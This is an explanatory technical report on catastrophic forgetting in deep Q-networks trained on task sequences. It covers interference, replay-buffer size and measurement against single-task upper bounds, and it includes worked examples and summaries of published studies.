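# Catastrophic forgetting in deep Q-networks trained on a sequence of tasks, and its measurement against single-task upper bounds

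## What a deep Q-network is and what it means for one to forget

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to act by trial and error. It estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. For example, a DQN that learns one game and then a second will often play the first one badly. A poor final score on the first game can also mean that the agent never learned it properly, so researchers train a separate agent on each task alone and use its score as the best attainable, called the single-task upper bound.

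### States, actions and Q-values

DQN is a reinforcement learning method, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. In the small video game Catcher, for example, the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The state is what the screen shows, the actions are moves of the paddle, and we can suppose the reward is 1 for each fruit caught and 0 otherwise. Most moves then earn no immediate reward. A step to the left is good only because it helps put the paddle under the fruit several steps later.

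The Q-value is a way of crediting that step to the left with the catch that follows. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less: a reward one step away shrinks by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Q-values of successive states hang together through the Bellman equation:

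Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

A program can keep these values in a table, with one entry per state and action, if there are only a few states. A video game has far too many screens for that. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, which is suited to images. The network's input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It has one output per action, so one pass gives the Q-values of all actions. With the same architecture and settings for every game, the network outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari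 2600 games and a human expert on three.

Unlike the entries in a table, which are independent of each other, the network's Q-values all depend on the same weights, so a change that corrects the output for one state also shifts the outputs for others. This side effect, called interference, is the source of forgetting.

### The training step

A DQN agent alternates between playing and learning. While playing, it follows an epsilon-greedy rule, making a random move with probability ε and otherwise the move with the highest Q-value. Without the random moves, an agent that overrated "left" early on might never find out what reward "right" would have brought. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there afterwards.

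Every move produces a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The agent stores each transition in a replay buffer. The buffer is usually first-in-first-out, so once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest.

1. Draw a batch of transitions at random from the buffer. Mnih and colleagues drew 32 at a time.
2. For each transition, form the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻). If the episode ended at s′, there is no future to count and y = r.
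3. Adjust the network's weights θ slightly, by gradient descent, so as to reduce the loss L(θ), which is the average over the batch of (y − Q(s, a; θ))².

The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of a second network, the target network, which is a copy of the first that changes more slowly. A DQN uses this copy because it computes its targets from its own estimates, whereas in supervised learning the right answers exist before training begins. If the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, every correction to the estimate would also move the target. The 2013 algorithm had no separate target network, but it is now a standard part of the method, and Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) include it when they write the DQN update in *Endpoint Replay*.

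In a hypothetical example from Catcher, γ is 0.9 and the paddle moves left while the fruit is still in the air, so the reward is 0. If the target network's highest Q-value for the next state is 0.8, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the network currently gives this move a value of 0.50, the error is 0.22, its square is about 0.048, and the update pushes the output up towards 0.72. Over many batches, these updates pass the value of a catch back, step by step, to the moves that led to it, but the loss for each update has no term for states outside its batch.

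### Why one task already calls for a buffer

Mnih and colleagues gave several reasons for storing transitions and sampling them at random, even though it would be simpler to learn from each one as it arrives and then discard it. None of these reasons concerns changing tasks. One is data efficiency, since a stored transition can be used in many updates. Another is that successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a batch of them is a poor sample of the game. Drawing at random from a large store breaks up this correlation.

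The remaining reason Mnih and colleagues give for the buffer is the one most closely related to forgetting. The agent's current Q-values determine where it goes, and therefore what data it learns from next. If "left" looks best, the training data come mostly from the left-hand side. If the estimates then shift to favour "right", the data shift too. Mnih and colleagues warned that such feedback loops could leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge. A buffer reduces these shifts by averaging over many past versions of the agent's behaviour. The training data therefore keep changing even within a single game, and the buffer keeps experience from earlier parts of the game in the current batches.

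In 2015 the same group at Google DeepMind presented a version of DQN that played 49 Atari games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that switching off experience replay severely degraded performance.

Q-learning can use old transitions, even though they come from an agent that played worse than the present one, because it is off-policy. The target is calculated using the best next action according to the present estimates, regardless of what the agent actually did next.

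Panahi and colleagues find that nearly every off-policy deep reinforcement learning method still keeps the last million transitions and samples them uniformly, as DQN did. Some methods differ, including streaming methods from 2024 that use no replay buffer, so DQN and its close relatives depend on replay, but reinforcement learning in general does not.

Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames with a replay memory of one million, so by the end the buffer held only the last tenth of the agent's experience. Within one game, this does little harm as long as the agent keeps encountering similar situations. If the agent switches to another game for long enough, the same first-in-first-out rule removes every transition from the old one.

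### Task sequences and catastrophic forgetting

A task sequence is a set of tasks that an agent trains on one after another, carrying its network weights over from each to the next. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) built one from five versions of the game Catcher. The fruit falls a little faster in each version, with the speed setting rising from 0.608 in the first to 0.728 in the fifth. They did not reset the weights, the replay buffer or the optimizer's internal variables between tasks. These tasks are similar, while other sequences switch between quite different games, and there is no reason to expect the same amount of forgetting from both.

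The alternative is joint training, in which the agent trains on all the tasks at once with their data mixed. In Catcher, batches would contain both slow and fast fruit throughout training. Joint training does not solve the problem of learning tasks as they come, but it is a useful check on why a network forgets. If a network masters all five tasks when their data are mixed but loses the early ones when it learns them in order, then it was large enough to hold all five, and training on them in sequence caused the forgetting.

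Catastrophic forgetting was first described before deep reinforcement learning existed. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found it in small networks that served as models of human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had all of them right, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts while still testing it on the ones. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. Ratcliff trained networks of various sizes on recognition tasks, presenting items one after another, and they also quickly forgot well-learned material as they learned new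 material.

McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and the literature also calls it "catastrophic forgetting". The word "catastrophic" contrasts it with the gradual forgetting seen in people. In a classic experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People gradually forgot the old pairs. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of this experiment on a network, an amount of new learning that left people about half right on the old list left the network with almost none of it right. Yet the network easily learned both lists when trained on them together, which is the joint-training check just described.

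A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some of what it learned. French describes a second measure, from Hetherington and Seidenberg, which is how long a network takes to relearn that material. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten it completely relearned it very quickly, though later work showed that forgetting is not always so shallow. Most measurements on DQNs use the score, which shows what the agent can still do without retraining, so "forgetting" in the rest of this report means a drop in that score.

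Researchers are still studying forgetting in reinforcement learning. Poole and colleagues build every method they compare on DQN, and Denker and Gepperth (2026), in *CRoSS*, use it as a test agent for their simulated robots. For large vision-language models, which take in both images and text, researchers now dispute whether reinforcement learning causes serious forgetting. Several recent studies found that it causes much less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that those studies relied on old or narrow test tasks, and they trained a model on five recent ones in sequence. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, average accuracy was 70.07% when each task was tested right after training on it, and 55.93% at the end of the sequence. Supervised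 fine-tuning went from 62.77% to 40.30%. Both methods forgot, though by these figures reinforcement learning lost less, about 14 points compared with 22.

### Two agents with the same final score

Luo and colleagues could measure how much performance their models had lost because they tested them on each task twice. Many comparisons of agents give only the final score, which doesn't show how much an agent has lost. Here are two invented agents, both tested on an old task after training on several later ones.

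| | Straight after training on the old task | At the end of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 40% |
| Agent B | 40% | 40% |

Agent A mastered the task and then lost more than half of its performance, while agent B never got past 40% and so has forgotten nothing. Anyone who sees only the right-hand column will treat them as the same case and may well try the same fix for both. A larger replay buffer might help agent A retain its skill, but agent B's problem lies somewhere in how it learned the task.

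The score taken straight after training separates the two, but it does not show whether 40% was a bad result for agent B. The task may be too hard for any DQN of this size to do better with this much training, or it may be easy, and something about learning it in the middle of a sequence held the agent back. To find out, one trains a fresh agent on that task alone, with the same network and the same number of steps. If the fresh agent reaches 100%, agent B fell 60 points short of what was attainable, and none of that shortfall is forgetting. If the fresh agent also stops at 40%, agent B did as well as could be expected.

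The single-task upper bound serves this purpose. Denker and Gepperth, for instance, train an agent on each task alone to get an upper bound on performance. This "bound" is a reference level rather than a strict maximum, because an agent that brings useful skills from earlier tasks can sometimes beat one that starts from nothing.

A model's average success rate can rise even as it loses some of what it learned. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured this in language models by comparing the current success rate on each problem with the best rate the model had reached on it so far. In one run on competition mathematics, the average success rate finished 7.7 points above where it began. Counting each problem at its best, the model had gained 15.6 points, but it had lost 7.9 of them by the end. The model trained on one fixed dataset rather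 than a sequence of tasks, and it saw the data in the order in which an earlier reinforcement learning run had produced it. When Shen and colleagues shuffled the same data, the loss shrank to 3.6 points.

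## Why training on a new task overwrites the old one

Forgetting comes from interference, the effect of an update on the network's outputs for states outside the training batch. The size of this effect depends on how much those outputs rely on the weights that the update changes.

### The effect of one update on another state

Let x be the state and action in one training transition, and let z be some other state and action, perhaps from an old task. The error on the transition is δ = y − Q(x), the target minus the current estimate, usually called the temporal-difference (TD) error. A gradient step gives new weights

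θ′ = θ + α δ ∇Q(x)

Here α is the step size. The gradient ∇Q(x) is a list with one number per weight, which is the rate at which Q(x) rises as that weight rises. For a small step, the output for z then changes by

change in Q(z) ≈ α δ [∇Q(z) · ∇Q(x)]

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, calculated by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. It is large when the two outputs depend strongly on the same weights in the same direction. With a step size of 0.01, an error of 0.5 and an inner product of 20, Q(z) rises by 0.1, whether or not its value was already correct.

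Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived this formula to study why Q-values sometimes grow without limit. The inner product is called the neural tangent kernel. In a table of values, each entry is its own weight, so the gradients of two different entries have an inner product of zero. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of the state's features, and the formula is exact. A deep network has no such simple form, and its inner products change as it trains. Its actions share all but the last layer, so updating the value of "left" usually changes the value of "right" as well.

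Over many batches, these effects add up in proportion to how often each transition is sampled from the replay buffer. Once an old task's transitions have left the buffer, they contribute nothing. Updates on other transitions still change the old task's Q-values, but no update corrects them.

The formula covers one small step, but training takes millions. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extended it to a full course of training for infinitely wide networks, where the inner products stay constant. Their version allows for changing batches and for targets held fixed for a while, as in a DQN. Even with constant inner products, the choice and order of the batches affect the final outputs. The analysis is an idealised account of a DQN, because real networks are finite and it assumes a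 deterministic environment.

### Two tasks and four weights

The smallest case of forgetting needs two features and two actions, left and right. Each action has one weight per feature, and its Q-value is the weighted sum of the features. Task A has a single state with features (1, 1), where the target is 1 for left and 0 for right. Task B has a single state with features (1, 0), where the target is 0 for left and 1 for right. All weights start at zero.

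Training on A raises the value of left from 0 to 1. Both features are 1, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the two weights for left rise equally, to (0.5, 0.5). The value of right is already 0, so its weights stay at (0, 0).

Now the agent trains on B alone. In B's state, left has the value 0.5 and should have 0. Only the first feature is active, so only the first weight changes, and left's weights become (0, 0.5). Right's value has to rise from 0 to 1, also through the first weight, so its weights become (1, 0). In A's state, left is now worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and right is worth 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent goes right, which is the wrong action.

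| | Weights for left | Weights for right | Values in A (left, right) | Values in B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| After then training on B | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A solution to both tasks | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The inner product of the two states is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, and that of B's state with itself is also 1. Every change to a value in B therefore changes the corresponding value in A by the same amount. If B's state had been (1, −1), the inner product would have been 1 − 1 = 0, and training on B would not have changed A's values.

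The agent forgot A because the training on B contained no data from A. It had enough capacity for both tasks, since the last row of the table solves both with the same four weights. Gradient descent reaches those weights when every batch contains both states. A replay buffer that still holds transitions from A supplies the missing data during training on B. Alternating between the tasks also works eventually. After a second round of A and then B, the values in A are 0.75 for left and 0.5 for right, so the agent goes left again.

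The agent did not lose its plasticity, or ability to learn, since it learned B perfectly. Plasticity loss and interference can occur together in DQNs, but Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a change of activation function reduced plasticity loss but did not cure interference.

### What a DQN adds

The targets in the example were fixed numbers, but a DQN calculates its targets from its own estimates, so an error in one Q-value spreads to others. Suppose interference raises the highest Q-value in some state by 0.3, and γ is 0.9. The target for the move that leads into that state is then 0.27 too high, and once the network has learned this target, the target for the preceding move is 0.243 too high. Achiam and colleagues describe how such errors can keep growing. An update raises the values of actions that are missing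 from the data, those values enter the targets for other actions, and learning the higher targets raises the values of the missing actions again. A target network slows this process.

Once the buffer holds none of the old task's transitions, the agent stops computing targets for that task, so those targets can no longer spread errors through the old task's values. Moving targets still do harm indirectly, because they keep producing new TD errors on the current task, and each resulting update shifts the old task's values a little further.

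In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) use "churn" to mean changes in a network's outputs for states outside the training batch. They argue that churn in the values changes which actions look best, that both changes bias the next update, and that these biases can build up over training.

A DQN is also sensitive to small errors because it chooses the action with the highest Q-value, however narrow the lead. If left is worth 0.72 and right 0.70, a shift of 0.03 in either can reverse the choice. The same shift would hardly matter in a model used only to predict the values. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens in Atari games. In a common variant called Double DQN, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states after a single update. They had asked more than 50 practitioners,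 including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000.

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of the reversals. The reversals continued at a similar rate when they fixed the data, and also when they replaced the network's own targets with returns observed in play, so moving targets are not necessary for the effect. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced the reversals substantially, and using a linear approximation instead of a deep network reduced them dramatically. Linear models are still subject to interference, as the two-task example shows.

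Most of these reversals do little harm while the agent is still playing the game. Some are useful because they lead the agent to try different actions; in many games, Double DQN learned well with almost no deliberate random moves. If a reversal turns out badly, the agent sees the result and trains on it. The agent gets no new results from an old task it no longer plays, so a wrong choice there can persist.

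Training on a new task is especially likely to reverse what a DQN learned on an old one when similar states in the two tasks call for different actions, since the network normally uses the same output units for both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a simple example in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, using two rooms that are each a 20 by 20 grid. The agent should head for the bottom right in the first room and the top left in the second. Its input includes the room number, so it can always tell which room it is in. When Liu and colleagues moved the agent permanently to the second room a third of the way through training, a DQN's performance in the first room collapsed. A linear Q-learning agent with entirely separate features for the two rooms kept its performance there.

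The problem is harder if the input doesn't identify the task. Suppose B's state in the two-task example had been (1, 1), the same as A's. Left would then need to be worth both 1 and 0. Joint training would settle on 0.5 for both actions, and neither old data nor extra capacity would help. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) studied tasks of this kind, in which the goal moves but the agent's observation stays the same. They gave the network a separate output layer for each task on top of shared earlier layers. They use "interference" only for this kind of conflict, which is narrower than its use here, and treat forgetting as a separate problem.

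### Interference within a single Atari game

In 2020, researchers mostly treated each Atari game as one task. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether parts of the same game could interfere with each other. They began with Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms and few rewards. Their agent was a version of Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines several improvements, with an added reward for exploring. It quickly reached a score of 6,600 and then stopped improving.

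Fedus and colleagues then trained a second agent of the same design, starting every episode from the position where the first had got stuck. The second agent had its own weights, so nothing it learned could damage the first agent's play in the earlier rooms. It reliably got further, with a maximum score of 14,500.

Adding a second agent doubles the number of weights and adds training time, so Fedus and colleagues also trained single agents for longer and with greater capacity. Neither change raised the score above 6,600. Lack of exploration was not a good explanation either, because the first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the point where it got stuck.

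They repeated the experiment on the full set of Atari games with a standard Rainbow agent and with DQN, starting each second agent where the first had reached its highest score.

| Change to the original agent | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Second Rainbow agent from the highest-scoring point | 25% |
| Second DQN agent from the highest-scoring point | 17% |
| One Rainbow agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
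| One Rainbow agent, twice the capacity | 7.4% |

An appendix to the study lists the median improvement from doubling capacity as zero rather than 7.4%, but both figures are far below 25%. The second agent improved on the first in about three quarters of the games. When Fedus and colleagues started the second agent from a varied set of high-scoring positions rather than a single one, the median gain for Rainbow fell to 11.9%.

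This design does not completely isolate interference. The second agent spends all its time on the later part of the game, whereas a single agent has to play through the earlier part first in every episode. Some of the gain may come from the second agent's extra practice.

Fedus and colleagues avoided the problem in a second experiment by measuring prediction (TD) errors instead of scores. They divided each game into segments by current score, trained a Rainbow agent on transitions from one segment, and tracked how the errors changed in the others. They held the target network fixed so that changes in the targets could not explain the result. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors in the rest. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. Breakout also showed interference, and training on later segments interfered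 more with earlier ones than the reverse.

The second agent had made little progress in Pong and a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, so the two experiments agree on these games. Together they are good evidence that a DQN-like agent can interfere with its own earlier learning even when its task stays the same. However, they covered only four games in this much detail, and the current score is a rough way to divide a game into parts.

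### Measuring interference inside the network

Fedus and colleagues had to stop and divide up the game to see interference, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted a measure they could calculate during training. They take a sample of stored transitions, calculate the squared TD error on each before and after an update, and average the change. If the average error has risen, the rise is the amount of interference; otherwise, the interference is zero. They summarise a whole run by averaging interference over the worst 10% of its stages, because a few very damaging stages can spoil learning but would barely show in an ordinary average.

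This measure is closely related to the inner product. For a small step on transition x, the squared error on z changes by approximately

−α [∇δ²(z) · ∇δ²(x)]

The update helps z when this inner product is positive and harms z when it is negative. The inner product of the Q-value gradients in the earlier formula measures only how strongly two outputs are linked. A strong link is harmful when the update moves a correct value and helpful when it moves a wrong one in the right direction.

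The two-task example shows a weakness in the approximation. After training on A, the errors on A are zero, so the gradients of the squared errors are also zero and the formula predicts no harm from the first step on B. Recalculating the errors on A after training on B gives a squared error of 0.25 for left and 1 for right. Liu and colleagues prefer this direct calculation, which also takes less computation because it needs no extra gradients.

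Liu and colleagues trained 720 agents on two standard control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, to test whether their measure of interference predicts behaviour. They varied the buffer size, the width of the network and the number of updates between changes of policy, and gave half of the agents a target network. They compared interference with degradation, the drop from an agent's best performance so far, and found that the two were strongly correlated among agents with target networks. Many of the agents without target networks learned so badly that they had little knowledge to lose.

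Wider networks tended to have more interference and more degradation. This fits the two-task example, in which lack of capacity was not the agent's problem. Liu and colleagues used a slight variant of DQN that keeps the agent's behaviour fixed between changes of policy, and they did not control for all other possible causes of degradation, such as exploration. The correlation therefore supports the measure but does not prove that interference caused every drop in performance.

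Training agents to keep future interference low made those without target networks more stable and improved their performance. Directly encouraging gradients to point the same way worked much less well.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measure change across tasks instead of single updates. They compare the agent before and after it trains on a new task, using the states that the old agent visited. The new agent may avoid states that mattered in the old task, so a comparison based on its own visits would miss changes there. One version of their measure compares Q-values, and the other compares policies, which are the probabilities of choosing each action.

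Sun and colleagues prefer the policy version because Q-values depend on the scale of the rewards. If a game's rewards were ten times larger, the squared change in its Q-values would be a hundred times larger, even if the agent played the same way. The policy version also captures the change in the agent's choice in the two-task example. The Q-value version measures only the change in the value of the action the old agent would have taken, which in A is left. It therefore includes left's fall from 1 to 0.5 but not right's rise from 0 to 1, without which the agent would still have gone left.

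These measures help explain a loss of performance, but they don't replace a test of how well the agent plays. Q-values can become much less accurate without changing which action has the highest value, and one changed action at a critical moment can ruin an episode.

### Whether similar tasks interfere more

Similar tasks use the same weights, but they often have similar targets too, so an update for one may not harm the other. Similarity therefore does not always increase interference, although the inner product might suggest that it does. A simple extension of the two-task example separates the effect of shared weights from the effect of similar targets.

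Give each task one state, scale its features to length 1, and let c be the inner product of the two states. If c is 0 the states have nothing in common, and if c is 1 they are identical. Starting from zero, train one action's value to 1 on task A and then to a target t on task B. After the first stage, the value in B's state is c. The second stage moves it by t − c, and the value in A's state moves by c times as much:

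change in A's value = c (t − c)

If the tasks agree (t = 1), the change is c(1 − c), which is zero for unrelated or identical states and largest halfway between, at 0.25. If the tasks disagree (t = 0), the change is −c², so the loss grows with c and is total when the states are identical. The change therefore depends on both the overlap between the tasks' features and the agreement between their targets.

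Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that most forgetting came from the layers near the output, so they analysed a network with fixed features and a trainable last layer. This model also forgets little when the tasks' features barely overlap or when the tasks are nearly the same, and it forgets most in between. Their experiments with photographs gave the same result.

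Ramasesh and colleagues also found that tasks that look similar to a person may not be similar inside the network. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when the next task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, the network forgot the categories most like those in the new task the most. The researchers explain that the mixed first task had taught the network to represent animals and objects differently, so an update for one had less effect on the other.

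In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) likewise found the most forgetting at intermediate task similarity in a theoretical model. They separately varied the similarity of the features and the similarity of the readout, the weights that turn features into an output. For most fixed levels of one similarity, forgetting peaked at an intermediate level of the other.

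Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate task similarity. In the analytical model of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), high similarity always reduces forgetting, and the peak appears only when the model has far more parameters than it needs. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports classification experiments in which forgetting kept increasing as the later task shared fewer classes with the first. Tasks that share fewer classes can still overlap in the network's features, so these experiments may not have reached the point where the tasks stop affecting each other.

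Much less evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023, posted online in 2026), Graham tested the question with tabular Q-learning. The agent had to cross a network of connected points in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and another 2,500 on an altered version, and Graham then tested it on the original again. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, with ten degrees of alteration.

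Forgetting varied widely, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of task similarity alone. At the two simpler levels, average forgetting was high for the most similar tasks and for very different ones, and lower in between. However, there were few examples at these extremes, and the thesis does not name the statistical test it used.

Graham's measure of forgetting probably added much of the variation. It was the absolute difference in the number of steps before and after training on the second task, so an agent that improved also counted as having forgotten. Chance also played a large part in the agent's moves during the test. With Graham's settings, an agent 20 steps from the goal with perfect Q-values would value the correct move at about 0.135 and turning back at about 0.109, and would choose the correct move only about 1.3 times as often. Two tests of the same agent could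 therefore give very different path lengths, even with no training in between.

Even a better test with a table would be weak evidence about networks. The inner product between different entries in a table is zero, so training on a new task can change an old value only by visiting the same state and action again. In a DQN, training can also change the values of states and actions that the new task never visits, through features that the two tasks share. The theories of intermediate similarity are about this sharing. Graham acknowledges that the results may apply only to tables in settings like this one, and suggests deep Q-learning as a next step.

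Such a study would need a measure of task similarity. Sun and colleagues propose comparing the best possible Q-values or policies for the two tasks. This measures how far the tasks agree on what to do (t in the formula above), but not how much the network's features overlap (c). Two pairs of tasks could therefore be equally similar by this measure and still lead to very different amounts of forgetting.

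## How the size of the replay buffer affects forgetting

A DQN keeps correcting its values for an old task only while transitions from that task remain in the replay buffer. In a first-in-first-out buffer, the buffer's capacity and the length of the tasks determine how long those transitions remain.

### How quickly old data leave the buffer

Suppose an agent trains on each task for N steps, stores one transition per step in a buffer of capacity B, and does not empty the buffer when the task changes. Let k be the number of steps since the first task ended. The agent has now stored N + k transitions, N of them from the first task. If the buffer has room for all of them, the first task's share is N/(N + k). Once the buffer is full, it holds only the latest B transitions. The newest k of these come from later tasks, which leaves B − k from the first. So the share is

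- N / (N + k) while N + k ≤ B
- (B − k) / B once N + k > B, as long as k < B
- 0 from k = B onwards

A DQN samples its replay buffer uniformly, so the old task's share of the buffer is also its average share of each training batch. At a share of 25%, a batch of 32 contains eight old transitions on average.

No data from a task remains in the buffer B steps after the task ends, however long the agent trained on it. The buffer must have room for more than (T − 1)N transitions to still contain data from the first task at the end of a sequence of T tasks.

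If a task ends when the buffer is already full and N is smaller than B, its share stays at N/B while the buffer discards older data, then falls, again reaching zero at k = B.

The table gives the first task's share of the buffer when each task lasts 500,000 steps. The last column is for reservoir sampling, an alternative to first-in-first-out that keeps a uniform sample of everything the agent has seen.

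| Step | B = 500,000 | B = 1 million | B = 2 million | Reservoir, any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (first switch) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 750,000 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 million (second switch) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 million | 0% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 million (third switch) | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 million (end) | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

A larger buffer spreads the replay of each transition over a longer time, so more of it happens after the switch to a new task. The number of replays per transition stays about the same. With the usual DQN settings, the agent draws a batch of 32 after every four steps, which is eight draws per new transition. Once the buffer is full, the agent therefore draws each transition about eight times before discarding it, whatever the buffer size.

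### Four parking tasks

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the same numbers as the third column of the table. Agents learned to park a simulated car in four car parks that differed only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. An episode ended when the car parked, crashed or ran out of time. The agents trained on each task for 500,000 steps, in that order, and Nolle and colleagues measured their success rate on all four tasks throughout.

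One of the agents used soft actor-critic (SAC) with a replay buffer of one million transitions. Like a DQN, SAC learns Q-values from replayed transitions, but it has a separate network for choosing actions. The agent's success at perpendicular parking stayed steady throughout the second task and began to fall around step 1.25 million. Perpendicular training had ended 750,000 steps earlier, so by the formula a quarter of the buffer still came from it.

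The agent began to forget about 250,000 steps before the last of the old data left the buffer. Old data then made up a quarter of each batch, which may have been too little to preserve the old Q-values. The remaining data were also a narrower sample, since they came from the second half of perpendicular training. If the agent was already parking well by then, they contained few of the early mistakes from which it had learned what to avoid. From step 1 million, the agent was also practising 50° parking, which is less like perpendicular parking than the 25° version.

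Nolle and colleagues attribute the delay to the buffer, and they compare the agent that uses it with two others. One uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method that discards its data after each round of updates. Its success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply as soon as the second task began. Over the whole sequence, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of about 90 percentage points from its level at the end of training on each task. The other agent, Drama, learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent on experience simulated by that model. It also forgot soon after the switch, but Nolle and colleagues do not describe how much past data its model trained on, so PPO is the clearer comparison.

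PPO cannot easily learn from old data, so it was also trained with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Even in the best setting tried, the average loss was about 76 points.

PPO and SAC differ in much more than the buffer, and Nolle and colleagues did not vary the buffer's size. The best evidence for their explanation is that SAC's decline began in the middle of a task rather than at a switch. Running SAC with a buffer of 500,000 would test their explanation directly. The first task's share of the buffer would fall to a quarter at step 875,000, during the second task, and if the explanation is right, the decline should begin correspondingly earlier.

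Nolle and colleagues also ran the sequence in reverse, starting with parallel parking. SAC again kept its earlier skills as long as enough of the old data remained, while PPO and Drama forgot after the switches. But all three agents did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than when they trained on each alone. Nolle and colleagues suggest that starting with parallel parking left a bias that made the later tasks harder to learn. Forgetting therefore doesn't account for all of the low scores in the reversed sequence.

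In another run, the agents switched tasks at random after every episode for two million steps, which gave each task about 500,000 steps, as in the sequence. Their success rates were similar to those of agents trained on a single task, so the networks could learn to perform all four tasks at once. A SAC agent with a buffer large enough for the whole sequence would train on a similar mixture of data, so such a buffer would plausibly prevent most of the forgetting. However, an agent that alternates between tasks keeps collecting new data on all of them, unlike an agent that trains on them in sequence.

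Parallel parking was hard even for agents that trained on nothing else. PPO levelled off at about 60% success after a million steps, twice the usual training time, and tuning its settings for this task did not bring it to 100%. Part of the problem was the reward, which Nolle and colleagues had designed for perpendicular parking. It depended on the difference between the car's heading and a target heading, so a car parallel to the kerb but facing the wrong way had to turn around to earn the full reward. After they changed the reward to accept either direction, the agent learned to drive up to the space but stopped beside it. It learned to park only after further tuning with the new reward. Without the single-task runs, a reader could easily have mistaken the poor parallel-parking scores for an effect of training on the tasks in sequence.

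### Choosing what to keep

A first-in-first-out buffer keeps the newest data, which suits learning the current task but discards the oldest task first. Reservoir sampling assigns each transition a random number when it arrives and keeps the B transitions with the highest numbers, where B is the buffer's capacity. After t steps, every transition seen so far has the same chance, B/t, of being in the buffer. If the first task lasted N steps and k steps have passed since, its share of the buffer is on average N/(N + k), the same as in a buffer with room for every transition. This share never reaches zero, but the number of distinct first-task transitions in the buffer shrinks as the sequence goes on.

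A separate buffer for each task gives the designer more control, because they can reserve a fixed number of places for each task and decide how much of each batch to draw from each buffer. But the program needs a way to detect when the task changes, and if the number of tasks isn't known in advance, it must shrink the existing buffers whenever a new task arrives.

*ARROW* (2026), a method for agents that learn a model of their environment, combines the rules. It gives half its memory to a first-in-first-out buffer and half to a long-term buffer that matches the distribution of all past experience. Its baselines use a single first-in-first-out buffer of the same total size, 524,288 observations, so extra memory cannot explain a better score.

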